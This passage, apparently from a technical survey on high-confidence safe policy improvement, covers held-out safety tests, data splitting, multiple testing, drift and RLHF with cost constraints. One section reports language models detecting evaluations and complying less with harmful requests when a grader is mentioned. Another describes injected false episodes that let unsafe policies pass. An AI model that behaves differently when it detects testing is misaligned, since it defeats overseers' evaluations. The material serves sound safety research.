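For a yes-or-no harm, $b = 1$. In the earlier example of a 6% observed rate and a 10% limit at $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.04 and the formula gives $2.996/0.0032$, or 937 episodes. Halving the margin to 0.02 raises this to 3,745. Keeping the margin at 0.04 but making $\delta$ ten times smaller raises it only to 1,656, so higher confidence requires fewer extra episodes here than a narrower margin.

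These figures assume that the observed rate equals the true rate. A policy with a true rate of 6% will have a worse observed rate in about half of all samples, so it has only an even chance of passing with 937 episodes. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,460 episodes.

The exact binomial bound needs only about 430 episodes for the same 90% chance. A clinic that holds out four fifths of its records for testing needs about 1,825 days of data in total with Hoeffding's inequality and about 540 with the exact bound. If the clinic could use every day for both learning and testing, the Hoeffding total would still be 1,460, so in this case switching to the exact bound saves far more data than eliminating the split would.

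### Certifying that a harm is rare

For severe harms, the limit may be something like 1 episode in 10,000. The best possible evidence is a record with no harm at all. A policy with a true harm rate of $p$ produces $n$ harmless episodes in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For the test to be valid, this probability must be at most $\delta$ when $p$ equals the limit, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000.$$

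That is 82 years of daily records from one patient. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 million episodes, because it does not account for the low variance of rare events.

Avoiding the split would not reduce the 30,000 episodes needed. With fewer episodes, a policy just over the limit has more than a 5% chance of a clean record, so any method that approves every clean record would approve that policy more than 5% of the time. A method can use fewer episodes only if it assumes more about the environment.

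A policy is likely to pass a 30,000-episode test only if it is much safer than the limit. A policy with half the permitted harm rate has a 22% chance of completing the test without a harmful episode, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows one harmful episode needs about 47,000 episodes. These numbers assume that the candidate policy generated the episodes. If the baseline generated them and only a quarter match what the candidate would do, 30,000 useful episodes require a log of about 120,000.

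### Where to split the data

If the test uses a fraction $f$ of the data, its margin of error is $1/\sqrt f$ times as wide as it would be with all the data. Holding out four fifths widens the margin by 12%, holding out half widens it by 41%, and holding out a quarter doubles it. But holding out more data leaves less for the search, and a search with too little data produces poor candidates. In one Mountain Car experiment, poor candidates accounted for more than half of the data requirement.

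Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, compared three ways of splitting synthetic data between choosing a rule and testing it. Each dataset had 1,000 records, and the algorithm chose among 2,500 rules for whom to treat. A new rule had to improve one outcome and keep at least 90% of the baseline's value on another, with a failure probability of 10%. The algorithm returned a new rule in 51% of runs when it used 25% of the data to choose one, in 40% when it used half, and in 21% when it used 75%. The average improvement also fell, from 0.051 to 0.018.

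Test data were scarcer than training data in this experiment, but the effects were large relative to the noise, so 250 records were often enough to find a good rule. With weaker effects, a choice based on so few records would be close to random. UMass Amherst lists the best split as an open problem. It suggests letting the search take more data from the safety set as needed, and stopping when the gain from a better candidate no longer outweighs the loss of test data.

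### Testing several candidates at once

A less drastic remedy is to keep the split but test more than one candidate. CSPI-MT does this for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as age or predicted benefit, is above a cutoff.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a list of cutoffs to test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as it predicts that every cutoff on the list will still pass. It uses the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on each listed cutoff's gain over the baseline. The bounds are loose enough to hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$ in large samples, so the algorithm can return whichever passing cutoff looks best.

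Testing ten unrelated candidates instead of one at $\delta = 0.05$ would widen each margin of error by about 56%. Candidates with neighboring cutoffs widen it much less because they treat almost the same people, so their errors tend to be correlated. CSPI-MT estimates these correlations from the data and simulates 10,000 sets of errors to find how wide the bounds must be.

Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with High Confidence Policy Improvement on two synthetic problems and on data from a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people. In the French problem, the algorithm had to choose the age cutoff for moving people from a private counseling program to a public one. At $\delta = 0.05$, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the older method did using Student's $t$ on the synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the French data. With Hoeffding's inequality, the older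 method never found an improvement, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline.

The extra candidates account for only part of the improvement. A version that tested only one cutoff also more than doubled the older method's success rate on the synthetic problems. Both new versions replaced plain importance sampling with the less variable doubly robust estimate. The extra candidates helped most when the score was only loosely related to who benefits.

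In a third synthetic problem, no cutoff was better than the baseline. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without testing it, gave a worse policy more than 80% of the time. CSPI-MT and the other tests stayed within the permitted error rate at every level tried, from 1% to 20%.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) does not split the data. It adds random noise to the choice of policy, a technique from data privacy research, to limit how much that choice can depend on chance patterns in the data. It first adds noise to each candidate's lower bound and shortlists the candidates whose noisy bounds are above a noisy threshold. It then computes the shortlisted policies' bounds without noise, on the same data, and returns the best policy that passes.

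The noise ensures that changing one person's record changes the probability of any shortlist by a factor of at most $e^{h/\sqrt n}$, where a smaller $h$ means more noise. To keep the overall failure probability at $\delta$, the final bounds must use a stricter level,

$$\delta' = (\delta - s)\exp\left(-\frac{h^2}{2} - h\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/s)}{2}}\right),$$

for some $s$ between 0 and $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.10$ and $h = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the best $s$ gives $\delta' \approx 0.081$, so the bounds are barely wider. With $h = 1$, there is less noise in the shortlist, but $\delta'$ falls to about 0.011.

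The main experiment used data from a large technology company that wanted to choose which users should get text messages, with 2,949 candidate policies. The new policy had to increase the number of users who stayed without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. Cho and colleagues drew 300 datasets of each size from about 13,000 records. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The three splits and a Bonferroni correction, which tests every policy on all the data but divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, each did so in at most 34%. None of the policies SNPL returned violated the constraints.

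On the synthetic data with stronger effects, the ranking reversed. SNPL returned a new policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 51% for the best split and 54% for Bonferroni. With 500 candidate policies instead of 2,500, Bonferroni returned one in 63% of runs and SNPL did in 19%. The objection to splitting is therefore right when there are thousands of candidates and the effects are small compared with the noise. When a good policy is easy to recognize, adding noise reduces the chance of returning a new policy more than splitting the data does.

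### Changing the policy only where the evidence is good

Petrik and colleagues objected that a single test can reject several good changes because of one bad one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* addresses this problem before the test. The algorithm finds the policy with the best estimated reward, then collects the others that it can't clearly distinguish from the best one using the data. Where these policies disagree with the best one, the new policy can abstain and use the baseline's decision. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so.

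Abstaining, or keeping the baseline's action in some cases, makes the test easier to pass because those cases add nothing to the estimated difference between the new policy and the baseline. Suppose a new insulin policy changes the dose on ordinary mornings and on mornings after exercise. The two groups are equally large and noisy, but the first change helps and the second has no average effect. Dropping the second change keeps the expected gain the same and reduces the margin of error by about 29%.

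The algorithm learns a policy for each of five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, tests them in order on held-out data, each at $\delta/5$, and returns the first that passes. On synthetic data with at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than both versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement it was compared with, and more often than just testing the policy with the best estimate. With 500 records or fewer, just testing that policy worked better.

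### Learn then Test

All of these methods have to account for testing several candidates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) give a general procedure for this in *Learn then Test*. They designed it for adjusting a trained prediction model, for example by choosing the confidence level above which the model reports an object in an image, but the procedure works for any finite list of settings $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ whose harm can be measured.

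For each setting, the recipe computes a p-value from the test data under the assumption that the setting is over the limit. If that assumption is true, a valid p-value is at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, so a small p-value is evidence that the setting is within the limit. For a yes-or-no harm that never occurs in $n$ episodes, the p-value is $(1-d)^n$, where $d$ is the limit. The same calculation gave 30,000 episodes for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

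The recipe then certifies a set of settings, and the chance that the set includes any infeasible setting (the family-wise error rate) is at most $\delta$. Because the guarantee covers the whole set, the user can pick any member for any reason, including its reward on the same test data.

Learn then Test offers several ways to certify such a set:

- Bonferroni certifies a setting if its p-value is at most $\delta/N$. This always works, but it becomes very strict for long lists.
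- Fixed-sequence testing puts the settings in order before anyone looks at the test data, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure.
- Graphical testing gives each setting a share of $\delta$. When a setting passes, its share goes to related settings, which then become easier to certify.

Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first setting that fails. It can certify an infeasible setting only if it wrongly passes the first infeasible one in the order, which has probability at most $\delta$. An insulin clinic could test 20 doses from most to least cautious, each at 5%, and the probability of certifying any unsafe dose would still be at most 5%. A bad order doesn't affect this guarantee, but the procedure may stop before it reaches any useful setting.

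The five policies in the abstention algorithm could also be tested this way. The algorithm starts with the lowest bonus for abstaining and continues after failures, so it must divide $\delta$ by five. If it started with the highest bonus and stopped at the first failure, each test could use the full $\delta$, and the algorithm could return the best policy that passed.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing certified much more useful settings than Bonferroni in their image-recognition experiments. They also tried a bound that held for every possible setting simultaneously, which did poorly because it guarantees more than the user needs. On a task with two kinds of error, the settings chosen by graphical testing at $\delta = 0.10$ exceeded the limits in 10% of runs, the most that $\delta$ allows.

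### Improving a policy round after round

A deployed system keeps collecting data, so its designers will want to improve the policy more than once. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes an incremental algorithm, Daedalus, that keeps a list of approved policies, starting with only the initial one. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest predicted reward for a fixed number of episodes, adds a fifth of them to the training data and the rest to the test data, and tests a new candidate. If the candidate passes and has a higher predicted reward than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and discards the test data.

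A variant called Daedalus2 keeps the test data, so its tests get stronger with every round. This breaks the independence that the proof requires. The data from the first test affect which policy runs next, that policy produces new training data, and the training data determine the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the data from the first test. Thomas and colleagues still recommended the variant, arguing that this indirect influence is small and that the caution built into their concentration inequality far outweighs it.

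Error rates in the experiments were below 0.6% on every problem, which is consistent with that argument. Repetition also improved the policies. With 200 Mountain Car episodes and either the $t$ or the bootstrap bound, a single run of the basic algorithm reached an average reward of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each improved policy produces data about better behavior, which makes it easier to certify the next improvement.

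These error rates don't measure the worst case, however. An algorithm can accept a bad policy only if its search produces one, and the initial policy in the grid world was chosen to leave room for improvement. A harder test would start from the best available policy, where every change is a mistake, as in the third CSPI-MT problem.

The guarantee also weakens with each round. The 2015 paper stated that over $k$ rounds, the probability of approving at least one policy below the required performance is at most $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to

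$$\min\{1, k\delta\}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound rises from 10% to 50% for ten rounds, and it guarantees nothing from 20 rounds on. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$ after $k$ rounds, or 40% after ten. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the smaller bound still holds.

### Trying again after No Solution Found

Suppose the clinic's candidate has 33 bad days in the 400 held-out days, four too many to pass the exact binomial test. The staff notice in the test records that nine of the bad days followed late dinners. They adjust the dose for late dinners and test the new candidate on the same records. Even if the cluster was a coincidence, the new candidate can look safer on these records because the staff designed it around those nine days. The proof requires a candidate chosen without the test data, so passing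 this second test gives no safety guarantee at any $\delta$.

The simplest solution is to use new test data. The old records then become training data, so the staff can study them freely. Each new test has its own valid $\delta$, but the error probabilities add up over repeated attempts, as they do over rounds of Daedalus.

To keep the total error probability at 5%, the team can divide it among the tests in advance. It can run ten tests at 0.5% each, or an unlimited series at 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. For the clinic's margin of 0.04 under Hoeffding's inequality, a test at 0.5% needs 1,656 days of data. Ten such tests, each on fresh data, would need 16,560 days.

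With a divided budget, the team can reuse the same 1,656 days, as long as it learns only whether each candidate passed or failed and stops at the first pass. The second candidate is whatever the team would propose after one failure, the third after two, and so on. The training data determine all ten candidates before the first test, so Bonferroni applies. If the team continues after a pass, each result can lead to a different next candidate. Ten rounds then allow up to 1,023 different candidates, and the budget has to cover all of them.

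Developers of medical software face this problem when they update a product often and can't assemble a new test set each time. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, say the established solution is to report only coarse test results and apply a Bonferroni correction for all the modifications a developer might try. They consider this too strict when most modifications are improvements or resemble one another, and develop corrections that account for the similarity.

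Sometimes the candidate is fine and the team only needs more data. But repeating an ordinary 5% test as new days come in is invalid, because each repeat adds another chance of approving an unsafe policy. A policy barely over the limit would almost certainly pass sooner or later. Sequentially valid tests solve this problem, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains them in terms of betting. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets every day that the policy is within the limit. For a limit of 10% bad days, the wealth could be multiplied by 1.044 after a good day and by 0.6 after a bad one. If the true rate is 10% or more, the expected wealth never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta = 20$ is at most 5%. The team can therefore check every day and approve the policy as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

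These multipliers suit a policy with a true rate of 6%, which would pass after about 300 days on average. The fixed-size exact test needed about 430 days for a 90% chance of passing. Some runs take much longer than average, and a policy with a true rate closer to 10% takes even longer or may never pass.

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe an adaptive version of Learn then Test that keeps a separate wealth for each setting and uses the results so far to choose which setting to try next. It finds reliable settings with far fewer trials than testing them all equally, and the guarantee holds no matter when the user stops. This can be done safely in a simulator, but with patients it would mean trying settings that nobody has certified yet.

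## What happens when deployment differs from the test data

The proof behind the held-out safety test assumes that the test episodes are independent draws from the conditions in which the policy will run. If they are not, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the clinic example, 24 bad days in 400 gave an upper bound of 8.3%, but that figure applies only to the patients, meals and sensors that produced those 400 days. It can mislead the clinic if some records are false, patients' bodies change, different patients arrive, or the policy acts differently after the test.

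### Corrupted records

Even simple recording errors can let an unsafe policy pass a safety test. If 12% of a policy's days are bad and the glucose sensor misses 30% of those days, the recorded rate is about 8.4%. The policy's chance of passing the exact binomial test at a 10% limit then rises from about 0.1% to 23%.

Importance sampling makes the problem worse because one episode can carry a very large weight. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured this effect by adding false episodes, chosen to do the most damage, to 1,500 genuine episodes from a small grid world and another 1,500 from a diabetes simulator. In each case the candidate policy was worse than the baseline (in the diabetes simulator, it earned 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.218). The candidate passed almost every time with 49 false episodes, about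 3% of the data, under ordinary importance sampling, and with only one under weighted importance sampling. Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding that the ordinary version is more robust. The weighted version estimates the candidate's reward more accurately, so a smaller increase is enough to raise the estimate above the baseline.

Their repair, called Panacea, caps every importance weight at a number $c$. The user supplies an upper limit $k$ on the number of false episodes and the largest amount $\alpha$ by which those episodes may raise the lower bound on reward. For $n$ genuine episodes, ordinary importance sampling and Hoeffding's inequality, the cap is

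$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\dfrac{k}{n+k} + \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}}.$$

The first term in the denominator is the share of false episodes, and the other two account for the slightly narrower margin that $k$ extra episodes produce. With $n = 1{,}500$, $k = 49$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is about 3.1. If the user then requires the candidate to beat the baseline by $\alpha$, the failure probability is again at most $\delta$, whatever the false episodes contain. The cap is conservative for reward, but it makes NSF more common.

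With ordinary importance sampling and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bad candidate never passed the safety test, even with about 150 false episodes. With weighted importance sampling and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bad diabetes policy needed 65 false episodes to pass, instead of one.

NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer found the scope narrow, and another objected that it is unclear how much worse this worst case is than the errors in real data. A third noted that the user has to know a limit on the number of corrupted episodes, which may be realistic in some fields but not in others. The reviews also include a question about the experiments with $\alpha$ of 1 or more, since expected reward can't exceed 1 and such a setting seems to protect nothing.

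The objection about realism is fair, because an ordinary mistake will rarely combine the largest possible weight with the largest possible reward. Ozisik and Thomas anticipate this objection, noting that a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 episodes in one morning. Whether or not such errors are likely, the experiment with a single false episode is a good reason to check the most heavily weighted records by hand before trusting a result.

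### Conditions that drift

A patient's sensitivity to insulin changes over time. Suppose the rate of bad days under a candidate policy climbs steadily from 4% to 8% over the 400 test days. The average is 6%, so the policy will probably pass the test. If the trend continues, the rate will exceed the 10% limit after another 200 days.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test a forecast of future performance instead of an average of past performance. This is impossible without some assumption about how the environment changes. The obvious one is that transition probabilities and rewards change only slightly between episodes, by at most $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_R$. Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward then changes by at most

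$$L = \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R$$

per episode, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. At a discount of 0.99, with $R_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon_P = 0.001$ and no change in rewards, $L$ is 9.9. Total reward can only lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes the bound excludes nothing.

They therefore make an assumption about performance directly: each policy's expected reward follows a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of functions such as sine waves, plus independent noise. Their algorithm, SPIN, keeps the split between training and test data but changes the test:

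1. It uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode, and does the same for the current policy.
2. It fits a curve to each series of estimates and extends it to the future episode of interest.
3. It measures the uncertainty of each forecast with a "wild bootstrap", which randomly flips the sign of each estimate's distance from the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.
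4. It switches to the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound on the current policy's forecast. Each bound gets half the permitted failure probability.

An ordinary safety test is the special case where the curve is a horizontal line. Allowing for a trend takes more data. If the clinic's 24 bad days are spread evenly over the 400 days, Student's $t$ bound with a horizontal line is 8.0%. With a sloping line, the bound for a day 100 days ahead is about 11%, so the policy fails the test even though its rate of bad days isn't changing.

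Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. They started from a policy that was nearly optimal at first, allowed a 5% failure probability, and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm. The table shows how often each method violated the safety requirement.

| Speed of drift | SPIN | Test that assumes no drift | Forecast without a test |
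|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no drift did worst when the drift was slowest. Faster drift makes the estimates noisier, so the test more often left the policy unchanged because the evidence was too uncertain. Under slow drift, the bounds were narrow but wrong. Ignoring drift just because it is gradual would therefore be a mistake.

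SPIN's failure rate went slightly over 5% at the two higher drift speeds. Its theorem holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and it reuses test data between rounds, as Daedalus2 does. SPIN achieved less improvement than the ordinary test when there was no drift, but more at every other speed. In a diabetes simulation with changing insulin sensitivity, its failure rate stayed near 5% even though performance did not exactly follow the assumed kind of curve.

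The method can't handle sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or a new sensor. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift. This assumption fails if the insulin doses alter the patient's sensitivity.

### A different mix of people

Sometimes the people stay the same and only their proportions change. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, calls this demographic shift. The assumption is that groups such as teenagers and adults become more or less common, while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. The repair is importance sampling over people instead of actions. For an average over the whole population, each record from group $t$ gets the weight

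$$w(t) = \frac{\Pr(\text{group } t \text{ in deployment})}{\Pr(\text{group } t \text{ in the test data})},$$

and the algorithm computes Hoeffding's or Student's bound on the weighted costs.

Suppose 320 of the clinic's 400 days come from adults and 80 from teenagers, with 12 bad days in each group. The rate of bad days is 6% overall, 3.75% for adults and 15% for teenagers. If half of the future patients are teenagers, each adult day gets a weight of 0.625 and each teenage day a weight of 2.5. The estimated rate rises to 9.4% and the $t$ bound rises from 8.0% to 13.0%, so a policy that passed before now fails.

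If the clinic doesn't know the future mix, Giguere's algorithm takes the largest bound over every mix the clinic considers possible. If teenagers will make up between 10% and 30% of patients, the worst case is 30%, the bound is 9.5%, and the policy passes. If the range extends to 40%, the bound is 11.2% and the algorithm returns NSF. The method assumes the clinic knows the exact mix in its existing population.

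Giguere tested ordinary Seldonian algorithms and the new ones on the student records from the earlier fairness experiments. The constraints were against unequal treatment of men and women, but this time the racial mix could change after training. After each training run, Giguere searched for the permitted mix that made the trained model least fair. The ordinary algorithms caused no violations on the original population. After the shift, they violated all five fairness definitions much more often than the permitted 5%, while the new algorithms stayed safe.

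That protection reduced accuracy and required more data. The versions using Hoeffding's inequality never returned a solution, though the versions using Student's $t$ eventually did so consistently. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) later addressed the same problem.

If the user can't say which groups will change, Giguere proposes limiting the total difference between the two distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This covers any kind of change up to the chosen size, which makes it very demanding. If the rate of bad days is 8% in the test population, a divergence of 0.01 allows a rate as high as 12% in deployment. To keep the rate at or below 10%, the divergence must be at most 0.0025. If two kinds of day are equally common in the test population, a shift to 53.5% and 46.5% uses nearly all of that. It is also unclear how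 a doctor would choose the limit.

### New environments

A policy may have to work for a patient who contributed nothing to the data. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case with algorithms that train on some environments and give probabilistic guarantees for others drawn from the same distribution. A held-out test can give such a guarantee only if it holds out whole environments (here, patients) instead of episodes.

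The sample size is then the number of patients, not the number of days. If the 400 test days come from 400 patients, Hoeffding's margin of error is 6.1 percentage points. If they come from four patients with 100 days each, it is 61 points, and recording those four patients for another year would not reduce it, because days from the same patient provide little information about anyone else.

It also matters what the test measures. A policy with 2% bad days for nine patients in ten and 42% for the tenth has an average of 6%, so it can pass a test of the average. The clinic could instead count how many held-out patients exceed the limit. To show with 95% confidence that at most one new patient in ten would do so, it needs 29 held-out patients who all stay within the limit. (This assumes enough days per patient to measure each rate accurately.)

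Simulators make it easy to generate new environments, but the guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It may not cover patients from a different clinic, or a real robot when the tests were run in simulation.

### A policy that can recognize a test

Besides assuming that the environment won't change, a certificate assumes that the policy will act in use as it did in the test. This is a safe assumption for an insulin formula, which has no input that distinguishes the two. But a language model may act differently in the test, because its prompt can contain signs of an evaluation. The test then measures only how the model behaves when those signs are present.

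In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to judge whether 500 conversations came from evaluations or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. Models can also hold this information internally without expressing it. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

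Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. The measured difference was close to zero on harmless prompts that were identical in both conditions, so noise in the setup doesn't explain these effects.

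Suppose the limit on compliance is 15% and the test uses the version of the prompts that mentions a grader. With enough prompts, an average model from this group would pass, because it complies with 13.2% of them. It would then comply with 18.0%, above the limit, when users send the plain version, and more test prompts of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

The models were just as careful when the prompt called the situation real, so this is not evidence that they behave well only to deceive a grader. Much of their apparent ability to detect evaluations also came from the format of the prompts. When Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several good detectors dropped to about chance. For a safety test, though, the difference in behavior matters more than the reason for it, because a model that reacts only to the format of benchmark questions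 will still be either more or less careful with ordinary ones. The remedy is to build the test from requests that look like those in deployment and to keep checking samples of real use.

### The same changes under other methods

Constraining cost during training doesn't avoid these problems, because a Lagrangian method or CPO limits the average cost only in the environment where it trains. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight such algorithms on simulated diabetes patients and tested the resulting policies on new patients. Policies that had kept the training patients safe frequently violated the safety requirements on the new ones. This happened across three diabetes types, three age groups and all the families of algorithms.

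Kwon and colleagues then added a shield at deployment, without retraining the policies. A model predicts the patient's blood glucose after each of the policy's most likely actions, adjusting for that patient's recent history. The shield makes the policy less likely to choose actions with dangerous predicted results. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates, whatever the model predicts. For PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the shield raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. The shield is useful, but it provides no bound on the probability of failure, because the predictions can be wrong and risky actions are discouraged rather than ruled out.

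Safe exploration is also vulnerable to drift, because it permanently discards environments that contradict the data, and a patient whose body changes may come to resemble one of them. The safe set is then wrong even if the designers chose the right smoothness constant. Ni and Kamgarpour's meta-learning method can adapt to a new patient only if that patient resembles the simulated ones.

Cautious offline learning, like the held-out test, depends on old records. One of the NeurIPS reviewers guessed that methods such as SPIBB would not be robust to corrupted data at all. Nobody has tested that guess in the work described here, but SPIBB's counting rule gives it some support, because with $N = 20$, twenty false records of a dangerous dose are enough for SPIBB to treat that dose as well understood.

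Monitoring after deployment can help with any of these methods. A clinic can run the betting test described by Farzaneh and Simeone in reverse, betting that the policy exceeds its 10% limit. It doubles its wealth after each bad day, multiplies it by 0.889 after each good one, and stops using the policy if the wealth reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. But if 20% of days are bad from the start, the alarm takes about 75 days on average, during which the patient has about 15 bad days. Monitoring therefore works well for frequent, mild harms and for slow drift, but it comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once.

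The usual response to an alarm is to go back to the baseline policy. That is safe only if the change in conditions hasn't also affected the baseline, so SPIN forecasts the performance of both policies before choosing between them.

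## Held-out safety tests for language models trained on human feedback

A language model's policy is its distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers usually treat one prompt and one response as a complete episode. This short episode makes a held-out test easier to run than in insulin dosing, because developers can have a candidate model answer thousands of held-out prompts without showing the answers to anyone who might act on them. The test data then come from the candidate itself, so the test doesn't need importance sampling.

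Harm is harder to measure in a language model's answers than in diabetes treatment, where a glucose reading shows whether a patient had a dangerous low. No instrument measures whether an answer about medication or explosives is harmful, so researchers train a second model to predict people's judgments, and the safety test bounds the average prediction.

### Learning reward and cost from comparisons

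Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already predict text. Developers first train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to give the better response $y$ to prompt $x$ a higher score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

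$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

A response that scores one unit higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three units higher should win 95%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SFT model keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without that penalty, the language model tends to learn responses that read badly despite their high scores.

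With one reward model, annotators must weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" follows the user's request better than a refusal but is more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm. Annotators also labeled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with both kinds of ranking, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which supports separating the two.

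The harm rankings train a cost model $C(x,y)$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The safety labels fix the zero point. For each response in a pair, the training loss includes the term

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,C(x,y)}},$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. This pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. It has the same effect as comparing every response with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

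Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method. Unlike the costs in robot tasks, these can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of +15, the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is very harmful. The developer can make the limit stricter by increasing a margin $d$ that is added to the average cost.

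Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this procedure on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The team also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the drop in harm, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts. Like other Lagrangian methods, Safe RLHF has no failure probability $\delta$ for the model it returns.

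### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine Safe RLHF with a held-out safety test. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into candidate data and safety data.
2. Train a candidate model on the candidate data, under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit.
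3. Have the candidate answer the prompts in the safety data, score every answer with the cost model, and compute Student's $t$ upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit $\tau$, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise.

After NSF, the developer may go back to the base model. That isn't necessarily safe, as Alpaca-7B's 53% rate of harmful responses illustrates.

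The pessimistic constraint in the second step is

$$\text{mean cost} + K(\delta)\times\text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau,$$

$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses per update and $n_s$ the number of held-out prompts. The second term predicts the margin of the coming test and doubles it, like the simple Seldonian algorithm. The first allows for the error in estimating cost from a small batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

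The main setup used $\delta = 0.1$, 4,000 held-out prompts, and 128 responses per update (32 on each of four GPUs). This makes $K(\delta)$ about 0.50, so the training target is an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A candidate that meets the training constraint is therefore about 31 standard errors below the limit, when 1.3 would be enough to pass.

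The standard deviation also changes which responses training discourages most. With multiplier $\lambda$, average cost $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty for one more unit of cost in a response is
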